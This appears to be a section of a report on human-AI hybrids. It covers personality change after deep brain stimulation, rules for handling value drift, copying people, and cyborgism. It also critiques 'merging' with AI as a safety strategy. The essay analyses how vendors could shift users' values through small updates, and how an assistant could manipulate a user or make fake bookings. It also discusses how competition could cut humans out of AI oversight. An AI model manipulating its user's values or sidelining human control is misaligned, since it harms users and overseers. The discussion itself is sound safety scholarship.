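Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials he was calling for might not show whether DBS directly causes such changes. The causes are hard to separate because Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality, doctors usually reduce a patient's medication after surgery, and someone who can suddenly walk again may behave differently for that reason alone. Researchers studying psychiatric patients must also decide what counts as a change. *Becoming more oneself?*,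 based on interviews with 18 people who received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses how difficult it is to define personality when someone has lived with the illness for years.

The best recent evidence is fairly reassuring. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked Parkinson's patients which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners rated those characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 4 showed a meaningful decline in at least one characteristic at six months and 23 showed only meaningful increases. The care partners' ratings gave similar figures. The study had no control group, and it could miss changes in characteristics that patients hadn't thought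 to list.

Two studies from 2025 are less reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 DBS patients and their relatives to recall how the patient had changed, typically about four years after treatment began. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, whereas relatives more often reported a decline. Memory may have distorted these answers, and without a comparison group the researchers can't separate the effects of DBS from those of the disease.

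In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients treated with deep brain stimulation (DBS), 23 treated with medication alone and 23 people without the disease. They conclude that DBS has no significant effect on personality, although the DBS group averaged 23.0 for extraversion, compared with 27.6 for the medication group and 29.8 for the healthy group. The DBS patients had also been ill about twice as long as the medication group, and nobody had tested them before surgery, so the study provides little evidence either way about whether the electrodes affect personality.

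Data remain scarce. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, noted the lack of randomised trials. A 2025 scoping review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, included 77 papers from the past decade. Of these, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies and only 2 reported quantitative data. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, another 2025 review, concludes that personality changes are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. That fits Merner's results, though large changes in a few patients remain possible.

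In Merner's method, the patient decides before surgery which of her characteristics matter, and afterwards she and someone who knows her well judge whether they have survived. An AI assistant could similarly ask its user, before she receives an implant, which of her aims she would least like to lose. Scharfenort's results on agreeableness suggest that the assistant should later ask someone else, as well as the user, whether she has kept those aims, because she may not notice how she has changed.

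### Freezing, following or endorsing

*Value drift* is a lasting change in what an agent wants, especially a change the agent would not have approved beforehand. An AI system that serves a hybrid could respond by *freezing* the values it serves at those the person held before she was integrated with the device, by *following* whatever she wants now, or by accepting only the changes she *endorses*.

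Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate. His socialist ideals make him want to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that the young man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her from it. An assistant that keeps to its user's earlier values is in the wife's position, except that a device may have helped to change the user.

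Freezing the target protects people from manipulation, since a vendor gains nothing by changing what its customers want if the AI system keeps serving their earlier wishes. But it also stops the system from responding to what people learn later. With a frozen target, Leggett's consent before surgery would have been final, although she gave it before she knew what the implant would do for her.

Zhao and Lin come close to recommending that doctors follow an implant user's present wishes. They compare the consent form with an advance directive, a document in which someone says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. Doctors don't normally use such a directive to overrule a competent patient who has changed her mind. Similarly, an implant user's wish to keep her device should carry substantial weight if she can still make decisions. Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask for consent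 again at intervals and to let participants keep the device if they leave a study. They note that the Chinese province of Hubei sets a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive implant, and worry that this may encourage removal by default if there is no corresponding arrangement for keeping one.

The argument is strong for Leggett because her implant only gave warnings. She wanted to keep it because of what it had let her do, and electrical stimulation had not produced that wish. For a closed-loop implant that affects mood, decision-making capacity is not enough, because a person can reason well from a desire the device produced. Following her wishes would then reward the manufacturer for making her attached to its product. Carroll's example of the AI that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist has the same structure.

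Endorsement seems to avoid both problems, but somebody has to decide which self's endorsement counts. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a case in 2004. DBS relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but calm and able to make decisions. His doctors switched it off and asked him to choose between life in a nursing home without stimulation and life in a psychiatric hospital with it. He chose the stimulation. His calm self had endorsed a self that his doctors considered unable to decide, and they could reasonably act on that choice. He would probably have given the same answer with the stimulator on, but they would have had much less reason to rely on it.

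### Ten small steps

Whether a gradual change is acceptable can depend heavily on who judges it, as an example constructed for this report shows. Marta's preference about selling her mother's house is scored from 0 (she would never sell) to 1 (she is eager to sell). She starts at 0. Her implant's vendor issues ten updates, each of which would raise her score by 0.1. At every stage, she is willing to accept a change of at most 0.1 from her current score.

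| Rule | Who judges the changes | Where the target ends |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Nobody; the target never moves | 0 |
| Follow | Nobody; the target moves with her | 1 |
| Endorse | Each stage judges the next step | 1 |
| Endorse | The first stage judges every step | 0.1 |

If each stage judges the next update, Marta at 0 accepts 0.1, Marta at 0.1 accepts 0.2, and so on until she reaches 1. Stage-by-stage endorsement therefore gives the same result as following. It would block a single update from 0 to 1, but the vendor can get around this by making ten small updates. If the first stage judges every update, it accepts 0.1 but rejects 0.2, which is too far from 0.

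Giving the decision to a slightly earlier self only slows the process. Suppose each update must be acceptable under the values she held two updates earlier, and the vendor repeats any update she refuses. Her values then change on one in every three attempts, and she reaches 1 after 28 attempts instead of ten. At 1, she would reject an immediate return to 0, because that change is ten times as large as any she accepts.

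The first stage is a safer judge if its limit is reasonable, but it would also block ordinary growth. People's values shift gradually as they raise children or lose friends, and few of us would want to be bound by what we could accept at fifteen. One improvement is to let the first stage judge the process of change instead of its size. Before surgery, Marta might approve any change that comes from experience or argument and reject any from stimulation she can't feel. The target would then end at 1 if talks with her sister had led her to sell, and at 0 if the implant had.

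This version seems the best of the three rules for devices that affect mood, but it depends on knowing what caused a change, which might not be clear from a log of the device's activity. An implant that lifts her depression could also be why she can face the talks with her sister at all. She could reduce this problem by saying in advance which effects she wants from treatment. Someone who trusts her later judgement completely could also choose to have it followed, and following it would then be a rule she had endorsed.

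### Extrapolation as a change of values

Yudkowsky's superintelligent AI would serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. It would calculate these wishes without altering anyone's brain. Marta could wake up tomorrow exactly as she was, so in that sense extrapolating her wishes isn't value drift.

For the alignment target, however, the two can have the same effect. If the AI calculates that Marta would reach 1 after enough reflection and then sells the house, it acts as though she had already changed. The AI may also calculate in small steps, adding a fact to its model of her, working out her new opinion, and repeating this until it reaches a Marta whom the present one would not recognise. Even if every imagined stage approves of the next, the first need not approve of the last, as the ten-step example shows.

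Yudkowsky recognised part of this difficulty. He used *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, and at a long distance she couldn't understand it. An AI that acted only on short-distance wishes would behave much like one that lets the first stage judge, and would also tend to block changes that people would later be glad of.

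Extrapolation does have an advantage over real change, because the AI can repeat it. It could present the same facts to its model of Marta in a hundred different orders and see whether she reaches similar conclusions. If she ends at 0 in half of them and at 1 in the others, the AI has a good reason to leave the house alone. A person with an implant lives through events in only one order, so nobody can check whether a different order would have changed the outcome.

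For hybrids, somebody must also decide which version of the person the calculation should start from. The AI could extrapolate from Marta with her implant on or off, and the two results might diverge further with every step. If the implant helps her think faster, it already makes one of the changes Yudkowsky asks the AI to imagine, which is some reason to start with it on, unless it also biases her towards particular conclusions.

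### Copies and shared parts

The cases so far have involved only one Marta at a time. Once a person is copied, she no longer has a single later self, which requires deciding how many principals there are.

Karpus and Strasser describe several early attempts to make a digital replica of a person. In one, researchers trained the language model GPT-3 further on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to tell the replica's answers to philosophical questions from his own, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett had agreed to the project on condition that no third party could use the replica and that it would not outlive him, and the researchers deleted it after his death. Few people would regard this replica as Dennett, because imitating someone's answers falls far short of sharing his psychology. Karpus and Strasser ask under what conditions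 a better replica could be a genuine extension of a person, even if it isn't identical to her.

If a person and her replica are one principal, an AI system should treat instructions from either as hers. Whoever controls the replica can then speak for her, so a company could retrain it to approve a purchase. When the two disagree, the system would have one principal with conflicting wishes. Even their agreement isn't always reassuring, because a replica can influence the original. Karpus and Strasser recount how an artists' collective used five years of a woman's search history to re-enact her life on film. When she met the actress who played her, she ended the conversation because she could no longer separate her own memories from the fiction.

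If the original and the copy are *two principals*, copying becomes a way to gain power. Suppose 60 people want A, 40 want B, and an AI system follows the majority. One supporter of B could win 61 to 60 by making 21 copies of herself. Having a person and all her copies share one vote would prevent this, but it would also allow sabotage. An opponent who secretly made nine copies of Marta and retrained them would leave her with a tenth of her vote.

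A better rule would divide a person's vote only among copies she chose to make. This would stop both tricks, at least where someone can reliably trace who made each copy. The rule seems less fair after the copies have lived apart for twenty years, since they may then be no more alike than sisters, and each would have a claim to a full vote. Children get full votes when they grow up, but nobody can produce 21 adult children in an afternoon to win an election. A long delay before copies gained a full vote would at least make that strategy slow and expensive.

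None of this applies to beneficiaries. If a copy can suffer, its pain is additional pain, whatever share of a vote it holds. A rule that counted Marta and a sentient copy as one beneficiary would ignore mistreatment of the copy as long as Marta was comfortable. But if they count as two, an owner could demand more resources by making more copies. Charging whoever makes a copy for its upkeep could reduce this incentive.

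Two people who share a component raise the opposite problem. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that each appeared to sense some of what the other saw or felt. They had different personalities and sometimes disagreed, and their family treated them as two people. If sharing brain tissue doesn't merge two people, sharing a decoder or memory server probably doesn't either.

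It is safer for an AI system to count two users of a shared server as two principals than as one. If it counted them as one, it could let one of them consent for both, and the more assertive user, or whoever could reach the controls, would gain authority over the other's body. Counting them as two could let the server's vendor influence two votes with a single change, so it is safer to treat their agreement as weak evidence of what either wants when the same component helped produce both answers. Giving less weight to people whose choices are less independent could also limit the vendor's influence, but a company could then reduce its customers' influence by making them more dependent on its product, and a married couple who always agreed would lose a vote for no good reason.

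## Hybrids as the party to be aligned, and merging as a safety strategy

In most of the cases so far, an AI system had to work out what a hybrid wanted and whether to do it. But hybrids can also harm people, so a hybrid may also be the party that needs to be aligned. This role is central to a proposal from several well-known technologists to reduce the danger of advanced AI by merging with it. They expect that an AI joined closely enough to people would share our aims instead of competing with us.

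### Three ways a hybrid can be misaligned

The writers discussed below don't divide the possible failures of a hybrid in this way, but three kinds are worth separating because they need different remedies:

- *Internal conflict*: the machine part works against the human part. Marta's driving implant is in conflict with her if a taxi company has paid the vendor to keep her off the road.
- *Outward harm*: the hybrid as a whole works against other people, even if neither part has a harmful aim. Marta's grocery assistant wrongs her neighbours with its ten fake bookings, for example, even if she never hears about them.
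- *Amplified harm*: the human part has harmful aims and the machine makes them easier to achieve. A landlord who wants his tenants out could have an assistant write a convincing legal threat to each of 200 households in an afternoon.

Reducing internal conflict can make amplified harm worse. If engineers make the landlord's assistant follow his wishes more faithfully, it will cause him fewer problems but help him do more harm to his tenants. Aligning Marta's assistant more closely with her would help the neighbours only if she cares about them and finds out about the bookings.

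### Cyborgism

In 2023, a group of researchers proposed cyborgism, a strategy for AI safety research. They use "cyborg" loosely to mean a person who thinks with a language model through special software, without any implant. They expected that humanity would by default lose control to autonomous AI agents, and they wanted to get as much useful research as possible out of AI before then. Instead of the obvious approach of building automated research assistants, they proposed leaving the model without goals and having a human supply them. An assistant that can replace a researcher has to stay on task and pursue goals, and building such systems brings that loss of control closer.

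Cyborgism relies on *base models*, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. A base model can continue a physics lecture or a ghost story, and proponents argue that it has no preferences that steer the text towards an outcome. Companies usually train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, which proponents think makes it more goal-directed and narrows what it can produce.

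Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which shows several continuations of the same passage as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, prunes the others, or goes back to an earlier point and generates more. By their definition, human preferences alone coordinate the thinking in a true cyborg.

A rough calculation shows how demanding that definition is. Suppose Loom offers eight continuations of 100 words each. Choosing one conveys at most 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. A hundred words of English contain roughly 500 bits, at about one bit per letter, so nearly all the information in the passage comes from the model. The user may still be in control, since 3 bits are enough to decide whether an argument continues or stops. But if all eight continuations share a slant, she can remove it only by noticing it and writing something herself.

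Readers raised a similar objection when the proposal appeared. One, who liked the idea, pointed out that the model also steers while it generates each passage, so the claim that only the human steers needs qualification. Another thought the most basic problem was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg she has become part of. A cyborg might also develop goals that neither part had before, which could harm others in ways nobody intended.

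Other objections concerned the human part. One reader recalled sessions in which the barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, and warned of lost sleep and despair. This suggests that a model without goals can still harm its user. Another reader argued that people with unlimited power tend to go mad, so a cyborg would need guardrails for its human part too, and designing those would mean facing the alignment problem again, with the added complication of biology.

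The proponents accepted much of this. They agreed that they needed a way to tell whether the human was still in control, and thought that only psychologically resilient people should try the method. One of them replied that seeing many branches at once makes it harder to mistake a generated character for a real person. Cyborgism was also meant to help a small group of researchers, not to make everyone safe by merging them with AI, and choosing those researchers carefully would reduce the risk of amplified harm. The proponents worried most that the tools would spread to people who build more powerful AI.

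The evidence that cyborgism works is mostly anecdotal. Cyborgism's most experienced user reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was too weak to contribute much directly to alignment research, but that they learned a great deal about language models from using it.

Even a successful version might not last, because making a tool more useful often means giving it some agency. The proponents illustrate this with a missile. Engineers can improve its shape and aim, but they can't predict every gust of wind, so at some point the best improvement is a computer that steers the missile to its target. Similarly, a record of all of a researcher's choices in Loom would be ideal data for training a model to choose without her.

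### The human-AI pair as the unit of alignment

Gutoreva and colleagues extend this concern from researchers to everyone who uses AI. They treat the human-AI pair as the unit of alignment because an AI that filters a person's options also affects the judgement she is supposed to use to supervise it, as the experiments on biased AI partners suggest.

Older work on automation assumes that a person can recover control if the system is reliable and keeps her informed. Gutoreva and colleagues think AI agents undermine this assumption, because the agents carry out long, multi-step tasks and can change how their supervisor thinks before she can intervene.

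One proposal is *co-regulation*, in which the human and the AI constrain each other. The human remains responsible for goals, values and the interpretation of context, while the AI finds patterns and explores what would happen under different assumptions. The AI should show where its claims come from, admit uncertainty, and prompt the user to check when the stakes are high.

They also cite a distinction between two errors in relying on AI. *Reliance loss* comes from delegating too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* from failing to recognise the cases in which the AI is better. Suppose a doctor is the better judge in 50 cases and her AI in another 50. If she follows the AI only in the 50 cases where she is better, she delegates at the right rate, but the worse judge decides every case.

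Co-regulation is mainly a remedy for internal conflict, and it may fail even there. If an AI can change a person's thinking so much that she can no longer supervise it, she may also be unable to do her share of the co-regulating. For example, a prompt to check a claim helps her only if she can still judge what she finds.

The proposal offers much less protection to other people. A fraudster who checks his AI's sources and knows when to trust it would be a good example of co-regulation. Gutoreva and colleagues do say that governance should cover the whole human-AI system, but the safeguards they describe concern how well the user thinks, and a user who thinks clearly can still intend to harm others.

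They acknowledge several limits of their work. Nobody has validated the framework directly, and how to measure co-regulation remains an open problem. They assume that the human and the AI influence each other continuously, which may be true only with sustained use or for certain tasks. They developed their claims mostly with chatbots in mind, so the claims may not apply to AI agents or robots. Their idea of the self also comes largely from Western societies, and people elsewhere may draw its boundary differently.

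*Cognition spaces* (2026) makes a distinction that could help measure part of this. It separates tightly coupled hybrids in which the human can still monitor, interpret and constrain the whole from those in which this control has weakened. Researchers could test for this control by planting errors in the AI's output and seeing whether the user catches them. But the landlord would easily pass this test, so it can't detect amplified harm.

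### The case for merging

Cyborgism and co-regulation are meant to keep a person in charge of the AI she works with. According to Futurism's *You could augment your intelligence with chips*, Elon Musk wants a closer connection, with people merging their brains with computers so that future AI neither conquers humanity nor leaves it behind. In 2017 he said the main obstacle was bandwidth, the speed of the connection between the brain and its digital extension, especially for output. His argument relies on the assumptions that people will lose influence because they communicate too slowly and that a faster connection would prevent this.

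Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, relied on a different premise in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet, so it would be better for humans and AI to be one team whose members care about each other. He thought a merger was probably the best possible outcome, and he counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as forms of it. He later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company.

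But people belong to one species and still fight each other. A merger might prevent a war between humans and AI but still give some humans a new weapon against the rest. Altman's argument works only if the members of the team would care about everyone on it, which is close to what alignment researchers are already trying to achieve.

Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) ties these ideas to human agency. It describes a "bandwidth problem": AI's capabilities are growing faster than our ability to direct, understand and govern it, partly because we still steer it through keyboards and screens. Pugnet contrasts *alignment-by-control*, which constrains the machine from outside, with *alignment-by-integration*, which connects human values and intentions to the machine directly. He thinks control may hold for a few years but only integration will last. He also argues that people have a limited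 period to choose the terms of integration before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

Pugnet describes three uses for brain-computer interfaces. They would let engineers use the brain as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, supply brain signals from which AI could learn what people value, and widen the connection between mind and machine.

The human brain is a doubtful blueprint, because people with human brains also commit murder. Brain signals might help an AI understand its user, with the same limits as in Zander's proposal. Neither function protects other people from a user with bad aims. In electronics, phase lock means that a circuit follows a master reference, and the manifesto's title leaves unclear whether the human or the AI would be that reference.

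Some people who favour integration also argue from evolution. They compare five possible relationships, in which AI is humanity's adversary, slave, isolated adviser, god or partner, and claim that only partnership is stable if humans are to keep a meaningful role. Conflict with an adversary ends when one side wins. Enslaving or isolating AI doesn't last because companies that give it more freedom will outcompete those that don't. Partnership could last, as it did for mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer survive outside the cell.

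The proponents want to create a similar mutual dependence on purpose. For example, no AI could move money or control weapons without approval from several systems under human supervision. They would also train AI so that it could not succeed without regular feedback from many different people, who could veto its decisions.

This argument has three problems. Its proponents concede that rule by a godlike AI might be stable, at least for a while, and exclude it mainly because humans would have no power. That is a good reason to avoid it but doesn't show that it is unlikely. Competition also threatens partnership just as it threatens slavery, because a company that skipped human approvals would be faster than one that waited for them. Finally, mitochondria are only a partly encouraging precedent. They have lost most of their original genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus, and we would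 need some reason to expect humans to end up in the position of the nucleus rather than the mitochondria.

### Ten bits per second

The bandwidth premise is easier to test than the others because researchers have measured how fast people communicate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, compares a wide range of activities and finds a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Which key a person presses counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. A typist who produces 120 five-letter words a minute types ten letters a second, or 10 bits per second at one bit per letter.

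The senses take in far more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate of about a billion bits per second for all sensory input, and a separate estimate of ten million for what one retina sends to the brain. The result also depends on what counts as information. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds, but about 13 when measured by its words.

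| Measurement | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| All sensory input | 1,000,000,000 |
| Output of one retina | 10,000,000 |
| Speech, counted by sounds | 39 |
| Speech, counted by words | 13 |
| Typical human behaviour | 10 |
| Mouse, able-bodied user (Neuralink's figures) | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's best cursor users | 8–10 |
| Typing with a Neuralink implant at 40 words a minute | 3 |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the cursor figures, because it uses the same conversion as the typist's rate, while the cursor figures come from a test of how quickly users select targets. Decoders of attempted speech are faster than the typing implant. In 2023, two American teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute from people with paralysis, or roughly 5 and 6.5 bits per second. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but an able-bodied person can already match these rates with a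 mouse or a telephone.

Interfaces will presumably improve, and Jiang doesn't deny that more electrodes can reduce errors and delays, but he objects to the assumption that human expression will speed up in proportion. He separates three quantities that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate, how much information a computer can extract from that activity, and how much a person can use, confirm and express. In 2025, for example, the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep, which it obtained by working out which tones the animals were hearing. Because the sheep weren't trying to communicate, that rate measures the information extracted from their neural activity, not their speed of expression.

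A decoder may likewise detect a word that someone has considered and rejected. If it sends the word anyway, it transmits more information but expresses her wishes less well. If it waits for her to confirm, her speed again limits the connection.

Jiang regards it as an open question whether the brain contains a much faster stream of thought that our slow hands and mouths hold back, but gives a reason for doubt. Mammals' brains vary in size by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because every brain has to match the timing of muscles that work at similar speeds. If so, the brain may have had little use for plans that run thousands of times faster than the body. This is only suggestive, since a brain could also think faster than it moves.

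The figure of 10 bits is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a comment by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Their objection does little to save the case for merging, because governing an AI means understanding plans and deciding whether to allow them, which is deliberate thought.

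Sending information into the brain may not solve the problem either. Jiang points out that copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would not make the recipient a pianist, because the pattern would have to suit the recipient's own hands, muscles and past experience. He leaves open whether a device could transfer purely factual knowledge. Such a transfer would be more relevant to governing AI, but nobody has demonstrated one.

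A person who makes decisions slowly could still control a much faster AI. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions every second. At 10 bits per second, a person could settle only 1% of them, and a connection to the AI a hundred times as fast wouldn't help if she still made choices at the same speed. But she could still control the AI by setting a policy and checking a sample of its decisions, as the owner of a large company does. For that she needs an AI that applies her policy honestly, and clear evidence of whether it does. Engineers can work on both without using brain implants.

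### The human part as a bottleneck

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that competitors may leave a person out of a hybrid if she adds little to what it can do. He reaches this conclusion while comparing types of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops in the middle of the motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over where this is safe, and under *aligned* control, it finds a rest stop because she probably needs a toilet. Under *delegated* control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that exercise would benefit her.

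His fifth type is the cyborg. He accepts that it may have advantages at first, but argues that the AI part will improve while the brain stays the same. The human will then be "nothing but a bottleneck", and the combined system will eventually exclude her, either openly or by making her approval a formality.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how strong this pressure could be. If an AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as a person, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

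1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is 0.9, the job can become at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI gets, because the human's tenth still takes as long as before. An implant that doubled the human's speed would raise the limit to twenty times, but a rival that used no human would have no such limit. *Cognition spaces* makes a related point about evolution, suggesting that selection could favour whatever improves the coupled system's performance. The person's control over the system might not improve performance.

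Yampolskiy allows that improving the brain through genetic enhancement or uploading might remove the bottleneck, but says that this would replace humanity with what is essentially another species. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) proposes adding living tissue instead. It agrees that the natural brain's capacity limits a brain-machine interface, because the brain has to manage the information flowing to and from the machine. It claims that adding *brain organoids*, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, would make the capacity for authentic consent unlimited. But each organoid adds only a finite amount, so this would seem to require an endless supply. It is also unclear why processing in the added tissue should count as the person's own consent.

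A better reply to Yampolskiy is that a principal's authority doesn't depend on her being useful. A homeowner usually knows less about building than the builder she hires, but it is her house, and he shouldn't knock down a wall without asking her just because asking would take time. Similarly, the human part of a hybrid may contribute no skill and still be the part whose wishes count. This is a good moral argument against excluding the human, but it won't stop a competitor who ignores it. Laws requiring human approval could, but people's safety would then depend on those laws and whoever enforced them, which is the kind of external control that Pugnet expects to fail.

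Yampolskiy also doubts that keeping a human in charge would be safe, since people give contradictory and malicious orders. This is amplified harm, and neither a faster connection nor a better brain would prevent it. He concludes that the control problem has no desirable solution, because either humans or machines must be in charge and neither is safe. This conclusion goes too far because it treats anything short of complete safety as failure. Societies have long reduced the danger from powerful people by dividing power among them, without making any of them perfectly safe.

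### Whether the person would survive

In an article for Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider worries that someone who merges with AI to avoid being left behind may not be there to enjoy the result. If microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the conscious parts of a brain with chips would leave a being that behaves like the person but feels nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, too many changes might produce somebody else. In an opinion piece that Futurism quotes, she wrote that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

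In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview in Scientific American, she discusses an imaginary product called Merge and warns buyers to be careful about even a single chip. She adds that consciousness might limit human enhancement but not AI, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might have no experiences at all. She is hopeful that tests could eventually show whether chips support consciousness. A test that relied on a patient's reports after the operation would be weak, because a chip that did the old tissue's job perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the patient felt anything.

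Her first reason applies only to devices that replace brain tissue. Neuralink's present implant adds electrodes and leaves the conscious brain working, so it would not turn anyone into an unfeeling copy even if she is right about chips. Her second reason depends on the theory of personal identity one accepts. Followers of Parfit would ask how much of the person's psychology continued rather than whether the person survived.

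But supporters of merging can't rely on this answer for long. Yampolskiy's objection applies if the device leaves the brain in place, because the slow human part remains, and Schneider's applies if the device replaces enough of the brain to remove the bottleneck. There may be a safe middle course in which the person becomes much faster and is still herself, but supporters need to show that it exists and that it would make her fast enough to compete with AI.

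### Power over implants and pressure to accept them

Merging would also create a new relationship with whoever makes the devices. In the UOC interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, Bublitz warns that neurotechnology may vastly expand today's limited powers over people's minds. He describes a company that monitors a player's brain during a game and shows her things such as red cars to see how she reacts. The company could discover desires she doesn't fully understand and use them to influence her. He says this is already technically feasible.

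One compromised update to a widely used implant could put millions of people in conflict with their own devices at once. Controlling AI from outside has a similar weakness if one company runs most of it, but people can at least log out of a chatbot. Bublitz thinks governments should respond to these dangers by strengthening existing rights, such as freedom of thought and mental integrity, instead of inventing new ones. He also insists that access to medical devices is a human rights issue, so a ban on all of them would wrong people with disabilities.

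*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) lists autonomy and inequality among the issues that implants for healthy people would raise. The two are connected, because someone can be free to refuse an implant and still be unable to bear the consequences of refusing. Suppose two employees compete for a promotion worth 10 points to each. Getting an implant means losing 4 points to risk and discomfort, but it guarantees the promotion if the other employee doesn't have one.

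| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| You have no implant | 5 | 0 |
| You have an implant | 6 | 1 |

Each cell shows your expected gain, assuming equal candidates have equal chances. You and your rival each do better with the implant, whatever the other does. So you both get one and gain 1 point each, although you would each have gained 5 if neither of you had got one. Nobody forced you, but a rule against requiring or rewarding implants at work would have left you both better off.

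Implants may also make people more productive, as supporters of merging could reply, and having more for everyone to share would change the numbers. But supporters themselves argue that unmerged people will fall behind, so they can hardly describe the choice as free of pressure.

### Aligned with whom?

Suppose merging works better than its critics fear. Marta survives, she and the machine agree about everything, and no one can tell the two apart any longer. Supporters might then call the merged being aligned, since it does exactly what it wants.

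A definition by Worley, which Yampolskiy quotes, shows what is wrong with this. Let U(x) be how highly someone values an option x. An AI system A is aligned with a human H over a set of options if, for any two of them,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In other words, whenever H thinks y is at least as good as x, so does A. If the merged being M replaces both H and A, the condition becomes that whenever M thinks y is at least as good as x, M thinks so too. Marta, a tyrant and an AI that wants to cover the planet in computers all meet this condition, so meeting it gives nobody else a reason to feel safe.

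The definition becomes informative again if we replace H with an unmodified neighbour, N. If N would rather keep the local park and M would rather build a data centre on it, M is not aligned with N. As LaCroix argued, a system is aligned only relative to particular principals. An argument that merging would align AI with humanity is therefore circular if the merged being gets to decide what humanity wants.

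The circularity is easy to miss because a merger can end a real internal conflict, as when Marta's device used to work against her and now shares her aims. This, too, is worth less if the device ended the conflict by changing her aims, and it is no evidence about whether her neighbours face outward or amplified harm.

A non-circular standard would have to meet several requirements:

- *Other principals.* People who haven't merged must help to set the target. So should the person as she was before the merger, through a record of the changes she was willing to accept.
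- *Independent evidence.* The hybrid's own reports can't be enough, because the machine may have helped to write them. Reviewers without implants could compare decisions made by merged and unmerged managers, say, without knowing which were which, and check what happened to the people affected.
- *A possible failure.* Somebody has to state in advance which results would count as misalignment. If every change in the hybrid's values counts as growth, no result could ever show that the merger went wrong.
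- *Power to respond.* People outside the merger must be able to limit what the hybrid does if it fails.

Hybrids need a voice in setting the alignment target alongside unmodified people, who may be prejudiced against them. A sufficiently enhanced being might also have good reasons that unmodified people can't follow, just as the ants in Conitzer's example can't follow the reasons of the humans trying to serve them. When no one else can understand a hybrid's reasons, others can still insist on results they can check or on steps small enough to reverse.

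The power to respond to misalignment is the hardest requirement to meet fairly. Developers can retrain a misaligned ordinary AI system or switch it off. If the hybrid is a person and the device is part of her, retraining the device without her consent would be an assault, and switching it off might disable or kill her. Societies already restrain dangerous people without rewriting their minds, by taking away a driving licence, limiting what one official can decide alone, or locking someone up after a trial. A hybrid might similarly have to lose access to weapons or bank accounts but keep its implant.
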